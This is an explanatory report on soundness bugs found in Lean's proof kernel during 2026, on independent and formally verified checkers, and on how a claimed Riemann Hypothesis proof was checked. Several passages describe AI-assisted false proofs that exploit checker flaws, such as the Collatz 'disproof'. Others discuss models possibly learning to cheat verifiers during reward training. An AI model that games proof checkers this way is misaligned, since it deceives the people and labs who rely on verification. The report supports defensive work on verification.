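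An author who types the definition into a Lean file cannot trigger this flaw, because the elaborator checks the arguments first, but a metaprogram can skip the elaborator and pass a definition directly to the kernel. De Moura called the flaw an implementation bug and not a hole in Lean's theory. That should reassure mathematicians with honest libraries, but it is less reassuring for a judge. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the false proof could also get through Comparator, because the faulty definition survives in an export file.

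nanoda did check these arguments, but it had an unrelated gap. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structure, such as the first number of a pair. It records which type of structure it applies to, and nanoda did not verify the recorded type. Jeremy Chen had already reported this, and the repair came a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean. Kumar's file put a faulty projection in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, so each checker missed the one thing that the other would have caught.

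According to Lean's notes, the nature of this bug allows it to be combined with an unrelated bug in a single proof. If one kernel ignores an expression completely, an author can put anything there, including whatever a second checker wrongly accepts. An honest proof would almost certainly not trigger both bugs. The remedy was to update both programs. Checking the proof with lean4lean would not have helped, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and has the same flaw.

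Accounts of Kumar's intentions differ. De Moura's postmortem reads like an account of a surprise, in which someone publishes an AI-assisted disproof that turns out to exploit two bugs at once. Kumar believed that the timing of the nanoda report was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen it, so he cannot have planned every step himself. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two formal-methods practitioners who call themselves Max and Thomas, presents the disproof as a deliberate demonstration. They write that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to launch his company, which relies on Candle, a verified checker he helped to write.

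Both accounts could be partly right, if the model's discovery surprised Kumar and he then chose to publish it as a provocation. Lean's notes credit him with discovering the bug and demonstrating the combination, which fits deliberate publication better. In that case, the episode is good evidence of what a skilled person can do with a current model, but poor evidence that a model will cheat when someone simply asks it to settle the Collatz conjecture.

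Breitner offered another explanation for the timing of the two reports, which was that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. A discovery from the previous week slightly supports this. Patrick Hulin had found a different flaw in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July.

### The repairs from July to September

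The table lists the soundness fixes by the release in which they first appeared. The details come from Lean's release notes for versions 4.32.1 (2026), 4.32.2, 4.33.0 (2026), 4.33.1 (2026) and 4.34.0 (2026). A dash means the notes give no information.

| First repaired in | What the kernel or Lean failed to check | Reached Comparator? | Reported by | Other checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
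| 4.32.1, 22 July | Undeclared variables in opaque definitions | No | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | – |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Arguments that disappear from nested types | Yes | Kiran Gopinathan (found by Ramana Kumar) | nanoda did not have this flaw; lean4lean did |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Whether a type might be a proposition, when its level is a formula | Yes | – | A second checker such as nanoda protected users |
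| 4.33.0 | Names that clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | No | – | – |
| 4.33.0 | A fault in the module system | No | – | – |
| 4.33.0 | Further cases of undeclared variables (possible soundness bug) | No | – | – |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Equality tests that depended on earlier tests | Probably | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI | nanoda refused both false proofs |
| 4.33.1 | Whether the proposition test had a meaningful result | Probably | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean is believed unaffected |
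| 4.33.1 | Overflow of reference counts | – | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI | nanoda unaffected |

Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, contains the three repairs from 4.33.1, and its release notes describe them together. Version 4.33.0 contains the repairs from the two July releases.

Hulin's flaw shows why some of these bugs never affected Comparator. The kernel failed to reject undeclared variables, like x in "x + 1 = 3" when nobody has said what x is, in opaque definitions, whose contents it never unfolds. It already rejected them in ordinary definitions and theorems. Exploiting the flaw required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's notes, such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the flaw gave an attacker nothing new. A judge who exports the proof and checks it in a fresh process was already protected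 against all of these attacks.

The level in the third row is a number that Lean assigns to every type of types. Prop, the type of propositions, has level 0. An author may write the level as a formula with variables, and the kernel did not recognise that some of these formulas could equal 0. It could then treat a proposition as ordinary data, which is dangerous, as the proposition test below shows.

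The entries marked "probably" are inferences. The notes do not state whether Selsam's findings got through Comparator, only that they matter for proofs from untrusted sources. But nanoda reads export files, so any false proof tried on nanoda must have been exported successfully. A Comparator that ran only the official kernel would have received the same data.

The proposition test is therefore the most worrying entry in the table. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof, so a judge who followed the strictest procedure in Lean's manual would presumably have accepted it too. In the Collatz case, someone had to combine two bugs and find a judge with an old copy of nanoda, whereas here both programs had the same mistake.

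### A cache that changed the result

The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test never confirms a false equality, but it misses some true ones. It may therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c.

To avoid repeating work, the kernel grouped expressions it had confirmed to be equal. Once it had confirmed that a = b and b = c, all three expressions were in one group, and a test of a against c succeeded immediately. The same test failed if the kernel ran it before confirming those equalities. Neither result is wrong by itself, because a failed test does not mean that the expressions differ. The inconsistency causes a problem when the kernel runs the same test twice and relies on getting the same result.

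For every inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, the rule for proofs by induction over that type and for functions defined by recursion. The recursor's type fixes what it takes and returns, and its computation rules determine its value. With a carefully built definition, the changing test result led to a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match, which allowed a proof of False. According to Lean's notes, an OpenAI agent wrote two different false proofs that used the flaw. The repaired kernel stores only the exact pairs it has tested, so the order no longer matters.

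The developers also added a second safeguard. The kernel had previously installed the recursors it generated without checking them, because they were assumed to be correct. It now checks each recursor's type and tests that every computation rule returns a result of the type the recursor should return. A weaker test, which only checked that the result had a valid type, would miss some errors. For example, if a recursor should return a number but its rule omits an input, the result is a function that still needs that input. The weaker test would accept this function because it has a valid type, even though it is not a number.

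### When a type is neither a proposition nor data

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. This is convenient because it usually doesn't matter which proof of a lemma a later argument uses, but the kernel has to prevent authors from extracting information from proofs. For example, one proof that there is a number greater than 2 might give 3 as an example, and another might give 5. If an author could extract the example from a proof, equal proofs would have to give equal examples, and 3 would equal 5.

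Before it allows a projection, the kernel therefore tests whether the structure is a proof. It works out the type of the structure's type and looks at the result. There are three possible outcomes:

| Result | Meaning | What the kernel should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prop | The structure is a proof | Refuse to take data out of it |
| Another type of types | The structure is data | Allow the projection |
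| Something else | The expression makes no sense as a type | Reject the whole proof |

The old test checked only whether the result was Prop, so it treated the second and third cases alike. An author who could produce the third case could get it handled as ordinary data. The repaired kernel rejects any result that is not a type of types.

The code for inductive types also contained its own copy of the old test, despite a comment beside it that the code should call the shared one. Fixing the shared test did not fix the copy, so the developers had to make a second change, which would have been unnecessary if the kernel had contained only one version of the test.

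### Flaws below the kernel

The flaws described so far were all gaps in the kernel's rules or in how it applied them, and someone who read its source code carefully enough could have found them. The overflow of reference counts was instead in the Lean runtime, which manages memory for every Lean program, including the one that runs the kernel.

With each object in memory, the runtime stores a count of the references to it. When the count drops to zero, the runtime frees the object's memory for something else. The count has 32 bits, so it starts again from its lowest value if it gets too large. An object with billions of references could then seem to have very few. The runtime would free it while the kernel was still using it, and the kernel might then read a different object from the one it had checked.

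The attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory to hold billions of references, an amount common on servers. In the repaired runtime, a count that reaches its limit stays there, and the runtime never frees the object. This wastes a little memory, but legitimate programs rarely reach the limit. Kernels that do not use the Lean runtime, such as nanoda, were never affected. lean4lean is written in Lean, so it was not exempt.

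Arithmetic was another weak point. Lean's kernel relies on GMP, the library in Chow's example of an error that two checkers could share, and the example proved realistic. According to Lean's notes, versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. That version came from an old collection of packages, which the developers used so that Lean would run on older systems. Lean's build now fails with an old GMP unless someone overrides the test or chooses Lean's own arithmetic.

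The developers also limited the size of numbers that the kernel will calculate. By default, a single number can take up at most 128 megabytes, enough for more than 300 million decimal digits. The limit stops a short proof from tying up a judge's machine with an enormous calculation. It also keeps the kernel within the range where people have used the arithmetic library most, so an undiscovered bug is less likely. Users who need larger numbers can raise the limit.

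While using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel, in one of Lean's functions for cutting up strings. For certain extreme inputs, the function's definition gave the empty string but its compiled version returned the whole original. Anyone who allowed native evaluation could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its blue ticks beside a purported proof of the theorem only a few lines long.

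Trail of Bits says this was not a kernel flaw. The list of axioms for the "theorem" included the extra one that native evaluation adds, which Comparator rejects by default. Niels Voss had suspected a year earlier that some of Lean's fast replacements for definitions did not match the definitions. The replacement in this case differed from its definition in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

The same kind of gap had appeared in April in software meant for more than checking proofs. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved it correct. In *Who watches the watchers*, Gopinathan (2026) describes using AI-assisted tests to find two flaws that the proofs didn't cover. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and the other was a memory error in the Lean runtime.

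A judge who lists only the kernel, the statement and the axioms as the trusted base would have missed the reference counts and the arithmetic library. An attacker does not need a flaw in the logic or in the kernel's source code if the kernel runs on software that can change the data it reads.

### What a small kernel is worth

Lean's kernel allowed several proofs of False even though the Lean Language Reference describes it as minimal, and some readers will conclude that small kernels have failed. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He did not want to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and might have another tomorrow, but the question in his title is a fair one about Lean, whose kernel generates recursors, rewrites nested types and evaluates functions. In HOL Light, ordinary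 code outside the kernel constructs inductive types from simpler principles, and the kernel checks every step, so a mistake in that code would usually make the construction fail rather than let a false theorem pass.

The repairs partly support Paulson's point. At least three of the flaws in the table involved the machinery for inductive types: the arguments that disappeared, the clashing names and the recursor that was inconsistent with itself. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also calls inductive types a vulnerable spot. But a simpler kernel would not have prevented the problems with reference counts or GMP, and HOL Light's small kernel did not stop scripts from altering its theorems.

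Kernels can be small for different reasons, and one is that they leave out checks. Lean's kernel lacked some checks partly because the elaborator already made them. For instance, the elaborator had always enforced a restriction on how a new type may refer to itself, but the kernel enforced only part of it until August. Leaving out such checks makes a kernel shorter, but the kernel then depends on other software to send it only valid definitions. Metamath's verifiers were short for a similar reason. The repairs in the table made Lean's kernel safer, and almost all of them added code to it.

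The developers had a fix for the Collatz flaw an hour after the report. They could work this fast because Gopinathan had supplied a short proof of False that led them to one missing check, and because they could add the check without changing what honest users may write. Finding and judging a repair would have taken longer if the mistake had been in the elaborator's much larger code and proofs had depended on that code.

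The fault that Trail of Bits found offers a comparison, although it is only one case. A developer proposed a fix for its memory error after about 90 minutes, and the team adopted it within roughly three hours. Fixing the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took five days. Both times are short by the standards of most software, so an attentive team also helps explain quick repairs.

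A fast repair still leaves some judges exposed. The hour began when Gopinathan reported the flaw, not when a programmer introduced it, and Kumar's file had been public for three days. If a model had found the flaw during training, perhaps nobody would have reported it. A repair also helps only those who install it. DeepSeek had trained its prover with a version of Lean almost a year old, and a laboratory that did the same again would miss every repair in the table. A judge who has kept the export files can at least recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel and withdraw any acceptance that no longer holds.

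No public information settles how OpenAI found the three flaws that Selsam reported. Lean's notes attribute them to adversarial testing with AI, which suggests a deliberate search. Max thinks it is unclear whether all of them came from such a search or whether some turned up when models tried to earn rewards by cheating. The answer matters because if a model found one of the flaws during training, the developers would need to find out how often it had used the flaw and what it had learned as a result, as well as repair the kernel.

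Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a false proof can survive expert attention, with the loser paying a charity of the winner's choice. Max wins if, within a year of their essay, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean users examine and discuss it, and nobody shows it to be flawed for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement. Max expects models to become good enough at cheating to produce such a proof, because training with verifiable rewards has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He also cites attacks on computer hardware that nobody had thought possible.

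Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more cheating too, but thinks experts will notice. A false proof has to look normal however someone examines it, and such tricks tend to be fragile. The elaborator rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz file when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source, and Lean's editor shows an error when a user tries to inspect it. Investigators can also load an export file into a clean copy of Lean and examine it there without running any of the author's code.

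The Collatz case supports Thomas, since anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see the cheat. But a claim to have settled a famous conjecture immediately attracts suspicious readers, and the file was small enough to study. Nobody examines the millions of proofs accepted in a training run this closely. Thomas himself worries about a short trick in a very long proof, now that models can easily write 100 million lines of code.

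## Independent checkers and checkers proved correct

A judge who worries about flaws in a kernel can require several independently written checkers to accept the same proof, or look for a checker that has been proved correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro expects more from either approach than from ordinary testing, because soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer did not anticipate the error and so wrote no test for it.

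### Writing the kernel again

A second checker must do everything the first does. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a kernel infers the types of expressions, evaluates them and tests whether two are equal. It also checks inductive types and generates their recursors. It doesn't need tactics, an elaborator or an editor, so one person can write it.

Lean 3 had several external checkers, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel. The redesign for Lean 4 made those checkers unusable, and new kernel features, added mainly for speed, introduced soundness bugs. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, the first complete external checker for Lean 4, partly to address these problems. Others followed, including nanoda, a Rust program that Comparator can run alongside the official kernel.

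This approach works now, on all of Lean, and needs no new theory. An accidental error does harm only if it occurs in both programs. A checker written in another language also has a different compiler and runtime, so nanoda was unaffected when reference counts overflowed in Lean's runtime. A proof about the kernel's rules would not have covered that fault. When two checkers disagree, at least one of them has a bug or the rules are unclear, so each disagreement is worth investigating.

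### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner (2026) opened the discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* on 19 January, about a public site that runs many checkers on the same files. James E Hanson soon noticed that the checker nanoda had wrongly accepted one of the files. The file declared a "theorem" that did not state a proposition, roughly like declaring the number 5 to be a theorem. This proves nothing false by itself, but Lean's rules forbid it.

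The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on invalid proofs, valid proofs, and corner cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, then by speed. A checker may decline a file that uses features it doesn't support, and crashes and timeouts also count as declining.

An earlier edition of the test suite had 49 invalid proofs. By late November 2026 there were 97, along with 150 valid proofs and 30 corner cases, and 36 checkers in languages as unlikely as COBOL and TeX. These are some of the results:

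| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected or declined | Processor time for Mathlib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official kernel, Lean 4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 2 | 16.0 minutes |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 40.3 minutes |
| ind-models | Lean | 0 | 0 | 36.0 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 6 | 17.0 minutes |
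| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 6 | 9.6 minutes |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 34 | Did not finish |

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proof, but only 15 rejected all 97, because the others declined some. Anyone can download most of the tests and fix whatever fails, so a perfect score mainly shows that a checker lacks the flaws people already know about. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site reports every failure of nanoda as a rejection, so some of its 97 rejections could be crashes. This makes no difference to a judge, since both outcomes are refusals.

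### One file that passes both

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 percent of hostile files. If their failures are independent, both accept 0.01 × 0.01 of the files, or 0.01 percent. In general, the first figure has to be multiplied by how often the second checker fails on files that have already fooled the first:

| Second checker's failure rate on files that fooled the first | Files that pass both | Chance that 1,000 random hostile files include one that passes both |
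| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 100% (identical failures) | 1% | 99.996% |

Even a modest overlap in the checkers' errors removes most of the benefit. If the second checker wrongly accepts a tenth of the files that the first wrongly accepts, ten times as many bad files get through as would if the errors were independent.

These figures assume that the author submits hostile files at random. An author who searches needs only one file that passes both checkers. The outcome then depends on whether such a file exists, and the percentages affect only how long the search takes. Such a file may exist even if the checkers have no flaw in common, because one file can contain several tricks. The Collatz "disproof" combined unrelated flaws in this way.

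A third checker still helps, because the author must get the same file past one more program, but it also means that more valid proofs are refused. In the Arena, nanoda declined two valid files and Lean4Lean rejected seven others, so a judge who required acceptance from both checkers and the official kernel would refuse 9 of the 150 valid proofs, or 6 percent. The rate should be lower for ordinary proofs, since many of these tests are deliberately awkward.

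### Why checkers fail together

The most obvious cause of shared flaws is copied code. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes an experimental fork of the nanoda checker, and the fork would inherit any flaw in the code its author left unchanged. Programmers can also copy a checker's logic without copying its code. The official kernel once assumed that a certain step always succeeded, and corrupted its own memory when it failed. The Lean Kernel Arena's *always-decline* includes a test for this fault that is also meant to catch it in other kernels that closely follow the official one.

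The checkers con-leche, con-ron and con-agua are written in Lean, Rust and assembly language. They gave the same answer on every test, including all 30 corner cases. A judge should count the three as one opinion until someone shows that they are independent, although identical answers don't prove a common design.

Another cause is the lack of a complete written specification. Where the rules are unclear, developers tend to consult the official kernel, and may copy a mistake as if it were a rule. The official kernel is not a stable reference either, since version 4.35.0 and a development build from November gave opposite answers on seven of the 30 corner cases. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, none of these cases is known to affect soundness, but they show that some rules are defined only in the code.

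Some mistakes are also easy to make independently. One invalid test fooled six checkers in five programming languages. By its name, it concerns the computation rules of nested types and Lean's principle that any two proofs of a proposition are equal. Four of the six, nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean-fast, do not look like versions of one another. They accepted 2, 2, 3 and 5 of the 97 invalid tests. If their mistakes had been independent, the chance that all four would accept the same test would be about

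97 × (2/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (5/97) ≈ 1 in 15,000.

This exaggerates the coincidence somewhat, because the four were chosen after the results were known. Still, a difficult rule that several programmers got wrong is a much better explanation than chance.

Checkers may also rely on the same input. A kernel can save work by using the facts about each inductive type in an export file instead of deriving them again. Kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, rederives two kinds of these facts, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*. If several checkers used the same fact without verifying it, one false entry could cause errors in all of them.

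AI could become a new source of shared mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel written entirely by an AI agent using Claude Code as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet the kernel accepted two invalid tests. If many developers ask similar models to write a kernel, the kernels may contain the same mistake even if they are in different programming languages. AI also makes a second checker much easier to write, so there will probably be more checkers, but with less variety than you would expect from their number.

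### From passing tests to a theorem

The statement "no file makes this checker accept a proof of False" covers infinitely many files, so no finite number of passed tests can establish it, although one counterexample can refute it. Ruling out exploits therefore takes a proof that covers every input. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, contrast this with the search for a proof, where one example is enough.

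They also show that better AI does not remove the difference. Any program that searches for exploits and answers "none" when its budget runs out will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, whatever model guides the search. A better model finds more exploits within the budget, but its failure to find one still doesn't guarantee that none exists. This result is about programs in general, so it does not show that any particular kernel has an undiscovered flaw. A particular kernel may well have a proof of correctness that someone can find.

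### Lean4Lean: what Carneiro has proved

Lean4Lean is both a second checker and the subject of a correctness proof. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could state and prove theorems about the program in the same language. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), he had a working checker and a formal definition of Lean's typing rules, but had proved little about the program. In the published version (2026), he reports that most of the main type checker is verified.

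The checker consists of many functions that call one another, and four of them are enough to break all the loops. Each has a specification, which in simplified form is:

- If the equality test answers yes, the two expressions are equal under Lean's rules.
- The result of either of the two evaluation functions is equal to the input.
- If type inference returns a type, the expression has that type.

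Carneiro proves these specifications by induction on how deeply the calls may be nested. At depth 0 the functions only return an error, so the specifications hold trivially. He then shows that if they hold at one depth, they also hold at the next. The program stops with an error beyond a depth of 1,000, which is enough for all of Mathlib. He needs a limit because some calculations in Lean's logic never end, so without it no proof could show that the functions always finish.

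The specifications cover only soundness, so the program can meet them and still reject a valid proof. The seven valid files that Lean4Lean rejected in the Arena therefore don't contradict anything Carneiro has proved. Five are performance tests and two come from larger projects.

Several parts are missing:

- Inductive types and projections have no correctness proof.
- Neither does the function that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted, and a kernel is unusable without it.
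- Some properties of Lean's rules are still conjectures, including that an expression has only one type, apart from types that are equal under the rules.

The proof therefore covers a type checker that works with a fixed set of definitions, but a judge needs one that can process a whole file. The gaps matter because several of the flaws found in 2026 involved inductive types or projections.

Carneiro thought he had proved the conjecture about types in 2019, but he found an error in his pen-and-paper proof while working on the formal version. The proof sorted derivations into numbered levels. When it combined a derivation at level 2 with one at level 3, it needed a result at level 3, but the construction only gives one at level 5, because it adds the levels. The error does not affect his proof that Lean's logic is consistent, which can avoid the conjecture, but the correctness proof for the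 checker needs the conjecture in some form.

### A bug found by a failed proof

The attempt to prove the checker correct has already exposed a soundness bug. Lean stores a number with each expression to show whether the expression depends on variables from outside it. If the number is 0, it does not, and the kernel can skip some work. The number has limited space, and when it overflowed, Lean printed an error message but continued with 0. The kernel then treated an expression that depended on a variable as if it did not. Carneiro could not prove that the stored number was always right, and he worked backwards from the failed proof to a contradiction that Lean's kernel would have accepted.

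Lean now crashes at that point, so the wrong value never reaches the kernel. But Carneiro's proof still assumes that the stored number is right for every expression, while Lean's visible definition implies that it must be wrong for some. He calls this an unsound assumption. The contradiction concerns only expressions that would crash the program, but in principle anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. For now, readers have to trust that the proof doesn't use the contradiction.

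Verification also led to an extra check on the kernel's fast built-in arithmetic, which is only safe if the library defines addition in the usual way. When a file defines addition, Lean4Lean tests that a + 0 equals a and that a + (n + 1) equals (a + n) + 1, which lets Carneiro prove by induction that the fast method gives the right result. The official kernel doesn't test this and relies on the standard library being in place. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, such checks tie Lean4Lean to a particular version of Lean, so its maintainers must keep up with changes to the library.

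Lean4Lean closely follows the official C++ kernel and uses the same data structure for expressions. This makes it less useful as an independent checker than one with a completely different design, because it tends to have the same bugs as the official kernel. But the similarity helps with verification, since a bug found while proving Lean4Lean correct is probably also in the official kernel, which most people use.

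### Why inductive types are hard, and a way round them

Most kernel rules apply to one expression at a time, but to check an inductive type, the kernel must read a declaration of almost any shape and generate new rules from it. A proof of correctness must show that the generated rules are safe for every declaration the kernel accepts. In the Arena, checkers wrongly accepted invalid tests 29 times, and in 24 of those cases the test's name refers to inductive types, nested types or recursors.

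A checker can avoid much of this by translating complicated declarations into simpler ones. For example, an author may define "even" and "odd" together: 0 is even, the successor of an odd number is even, and the successor of an even number is odd. A translator can replace the two definitions with one, P(k, n), in which k is 0 for even and 1 for odd:

- P(0, 0) holds.
- If P(1, n) holds, then P(0, n + 1) holds.
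- If P(0, n) holds, then P(1, n + 1) holds.

"n is even" now abbreviates P(0, n) and "n is odd" abbreviates P(1, n). The kernel needs to handle only single definitions, and the induction rules for "even" and "odd" follow from the one for P.

The checker still has to compare the result with the author's declaration. Suppose the translator wrote P(0, n) instead of P(1, n) in the second line. The definition would still be legitimate, but it would make every number even. The checker would catch this because the author declared a rule that leads from odd numbers to even ones, and the translation has no such rule. If the checker compares all the declared rules in this way, a mistake in the translator can make the checker reject a good file, but it can't add an unsafe rule to the logic.

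Lean 3 used this method for types defined together and for nested types. Carneiro explains that Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel to make it faster. The loss of speed may no longer be a serious objection to the method. One of the Arena's checkers, ind-models (apparently the lean-inductive-models project), seems from its name to use such translations. It got every valid and invalid test right and took only 7 percent longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

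### MetaRocq, Candle and con-leche

MetaRocq is a project to verify a type checker for Rocq in Rocq itself. Its developers have proved more than Carneiro has, including that their checker is complete. But as Carneiro notes, it can't yet check Rocq's standard library, because it lacks two features that the library uses. Lean4Lean supported all of Lean's features early, but its proofs still don't cover all of them. MetaRocq also assumes without proof that Rocq's termination check for recursive definitions is correct, although that check has caused soundness bugs in the past.

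Candle is a verified version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a language that has a verified compiler and that cake_lpr also uses. Candle's correctness proof covers everything down to the machine code. This is possible partly because HOL Light has a simple logic and a small kernel that leaves inductive types to code outside it.

| Checker | Logic | What its developers have proved | What is missing or assumed |
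| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean4Lean | Lean's | The main type-checking functions, for a fixed set of definitions | Inductive types, adding definitions, some properties of the rules |
| MetaRocq | Most of Rocq's | Type checking is sound and complete | Two features of Rocq, the test for recursive definitions, termination |
| Candle | HOL Light's | The whole system, down to machine code | The model of the processor |

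Candle has the strongest guarantee, but it can't check a Lean proof directly. As with Metamath Zero, the judge would have to trust a translation of the statement.

The Arena's results show how con-leche and con-ron behave on its tests, but not whether either has been proved correct. To assess a claim that a checker has been proved correct, a judge needs to see the theorem, its assumptions and the system that checked the proof, and must know exactly which program the theorem covers. For example, a proof about con-leche's Lean code would not automatically apply to con-ron, which is written in Rust, even though the two gave identical answers.

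### What a correctness proof has to assume

Even a finished proof of this kind rests on an assumption. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Lean's logic meets both conditions, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove that it is.

The consequence for checkers follows in three steps. Assume that the checker has no limits on time or memory and accepts every correct derivation.

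1. Suppose Lean's logic could prove that the checker never accepts a proof of False.
2. It can also prove that if False had a derivation, the checker would accept it.
3. It could then conclude that False has no derivation, which means that Lean's logic is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out.

Proving that the checker never accepts False therefore requires assuming something stronger than Lean's logic. Carneiro's consistency proof uses ordinary set theory plus, for every number n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove that any exist.

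Gödel's theorem still allows a weaker but very useful proof that everything the checker accepts has a derivation under the rules. Such a proof doesn't show that the rules are consistent. Jared Davis's 2009 thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, uses proofs of this kind to build a prover in levels. The first level is a proof checker simple enough that people can convince themselves it is sound by reading it. Each of the ten levels above it accepts new kinds of proof steps and so allows shorter proofs. To trust a higher level, one only has to show that whatever it proves also has a proof at a lower level, so the logic never needs to become stronger.

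A judge loses little by settling for the weaker result, because anyone who accepts Lean proofs already assumes that Lean's logic is consistent, and mathematicians have studied that question for years. Reading and testing cannot establish that a large kernel follows the rules on every possible file. In most of the kernel flaws found in 2026, the kernel skipped a check or applied a rule wrongly. A complete correctness proof would have ruled out these flaws in advance.

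Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof moves risk elsewhere rather than eliminating it. They also require the proof system to be consistent and fixed in advance, since anyone who can choose the axioms afterwards can prove anything. For a verified kernel, some of the remaining risk lies in the formal description of the rules, which might be wrong, and some in the compiler and hardware, unless the proof covers them. A flaw in the program that checked the correctness proof could also make that proof worthless.

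Independent checkers can reduce that last risk. If Lean's official kernel is the only program that has checked a proof about a Lean checker, a flaw in the kernel could hide a flaw in the checker. The Arena's test suite includes a 669-megabyte file named con-leche, apparently exported from that project, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it. Other checkers could test a checker's correctness proof the same way, and a flaw in the official kernel would then matter only if they also accepted the faulty proof.

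## November 2026: checking a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

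Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper that a referee could read. According to a guess in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this is more Lean code than people have ever written. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note at length. In it, Alpöge says that he and Claude "formalized the arguments without assumptions". He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out.

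Checkers could treat these files as hostile without suspecting Alpöge, because Lean's developers class every unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious and AI models had been finding kernel flaws all summer. On the day of the release, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that the checking would take weeks. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the theorem's formal statement and its proof in a joint announcement, which Mint (2026) quotes. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed it.

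### The checks in order

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of the checks and kept it up to date. The fullest accounts of it are Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. By 22 November it contained these results:

| Check | Result | What a failure would have looked like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile every file | All 175,187 compile without errors | An error message or a missing import |
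| Replay the stored proofs in Lean's kernel, file by file | All accepted | The kernel rejects a theorem |
| Rebuild the export file on an isolated machine | Identical, over 61.5 billion bytes | The two files differ |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard ones | `sorryAx` or an unfamiliar name in the list |
| Compare the five theorems with reference statements | All match | A statement, or a definition beneath it, differs |
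| Check the whole export with other checkers | nanoda and con-leche accept it | A rejection, crash or timeout |

Compiling shows that the release is complete and works with Mathlib, its only direct dependency. Dozens of people rebuilt it successfully, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. But DeepSeek's faulty proofs had compiled too, so a clean build alone would have been weak evidence that the proof was correct.

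The kernel replay rules out theorems that a metaprogram added without a kernel check. Replaying one file assumes its imports are correct, so the replays together form a complete check only if they all use the same versions of those imports. Checking the whole export in one run avoids this problem. By 22 November, nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the full export. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the official kernel's run and an end-to-end check were still unfinished on that date.

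The joint statement stresses that the checkers read an inert export, which kept them away from any malicious code in the Lean files. At 61.5 gigabytes, the export is about 3,500 bytes per line of Alpöge's source and less than a three-thousandth the size of the 200-terabyte SAT certificate from 2016. A machine with no network connection produced the identical copy, so the build had not fetched anything from the internet, and tampering on one machine had not altered the result. Hostile code that did the same thing on every machine would still have produced matching exports. But it could only have changed the exported data, which would still have had to pass the checkers.

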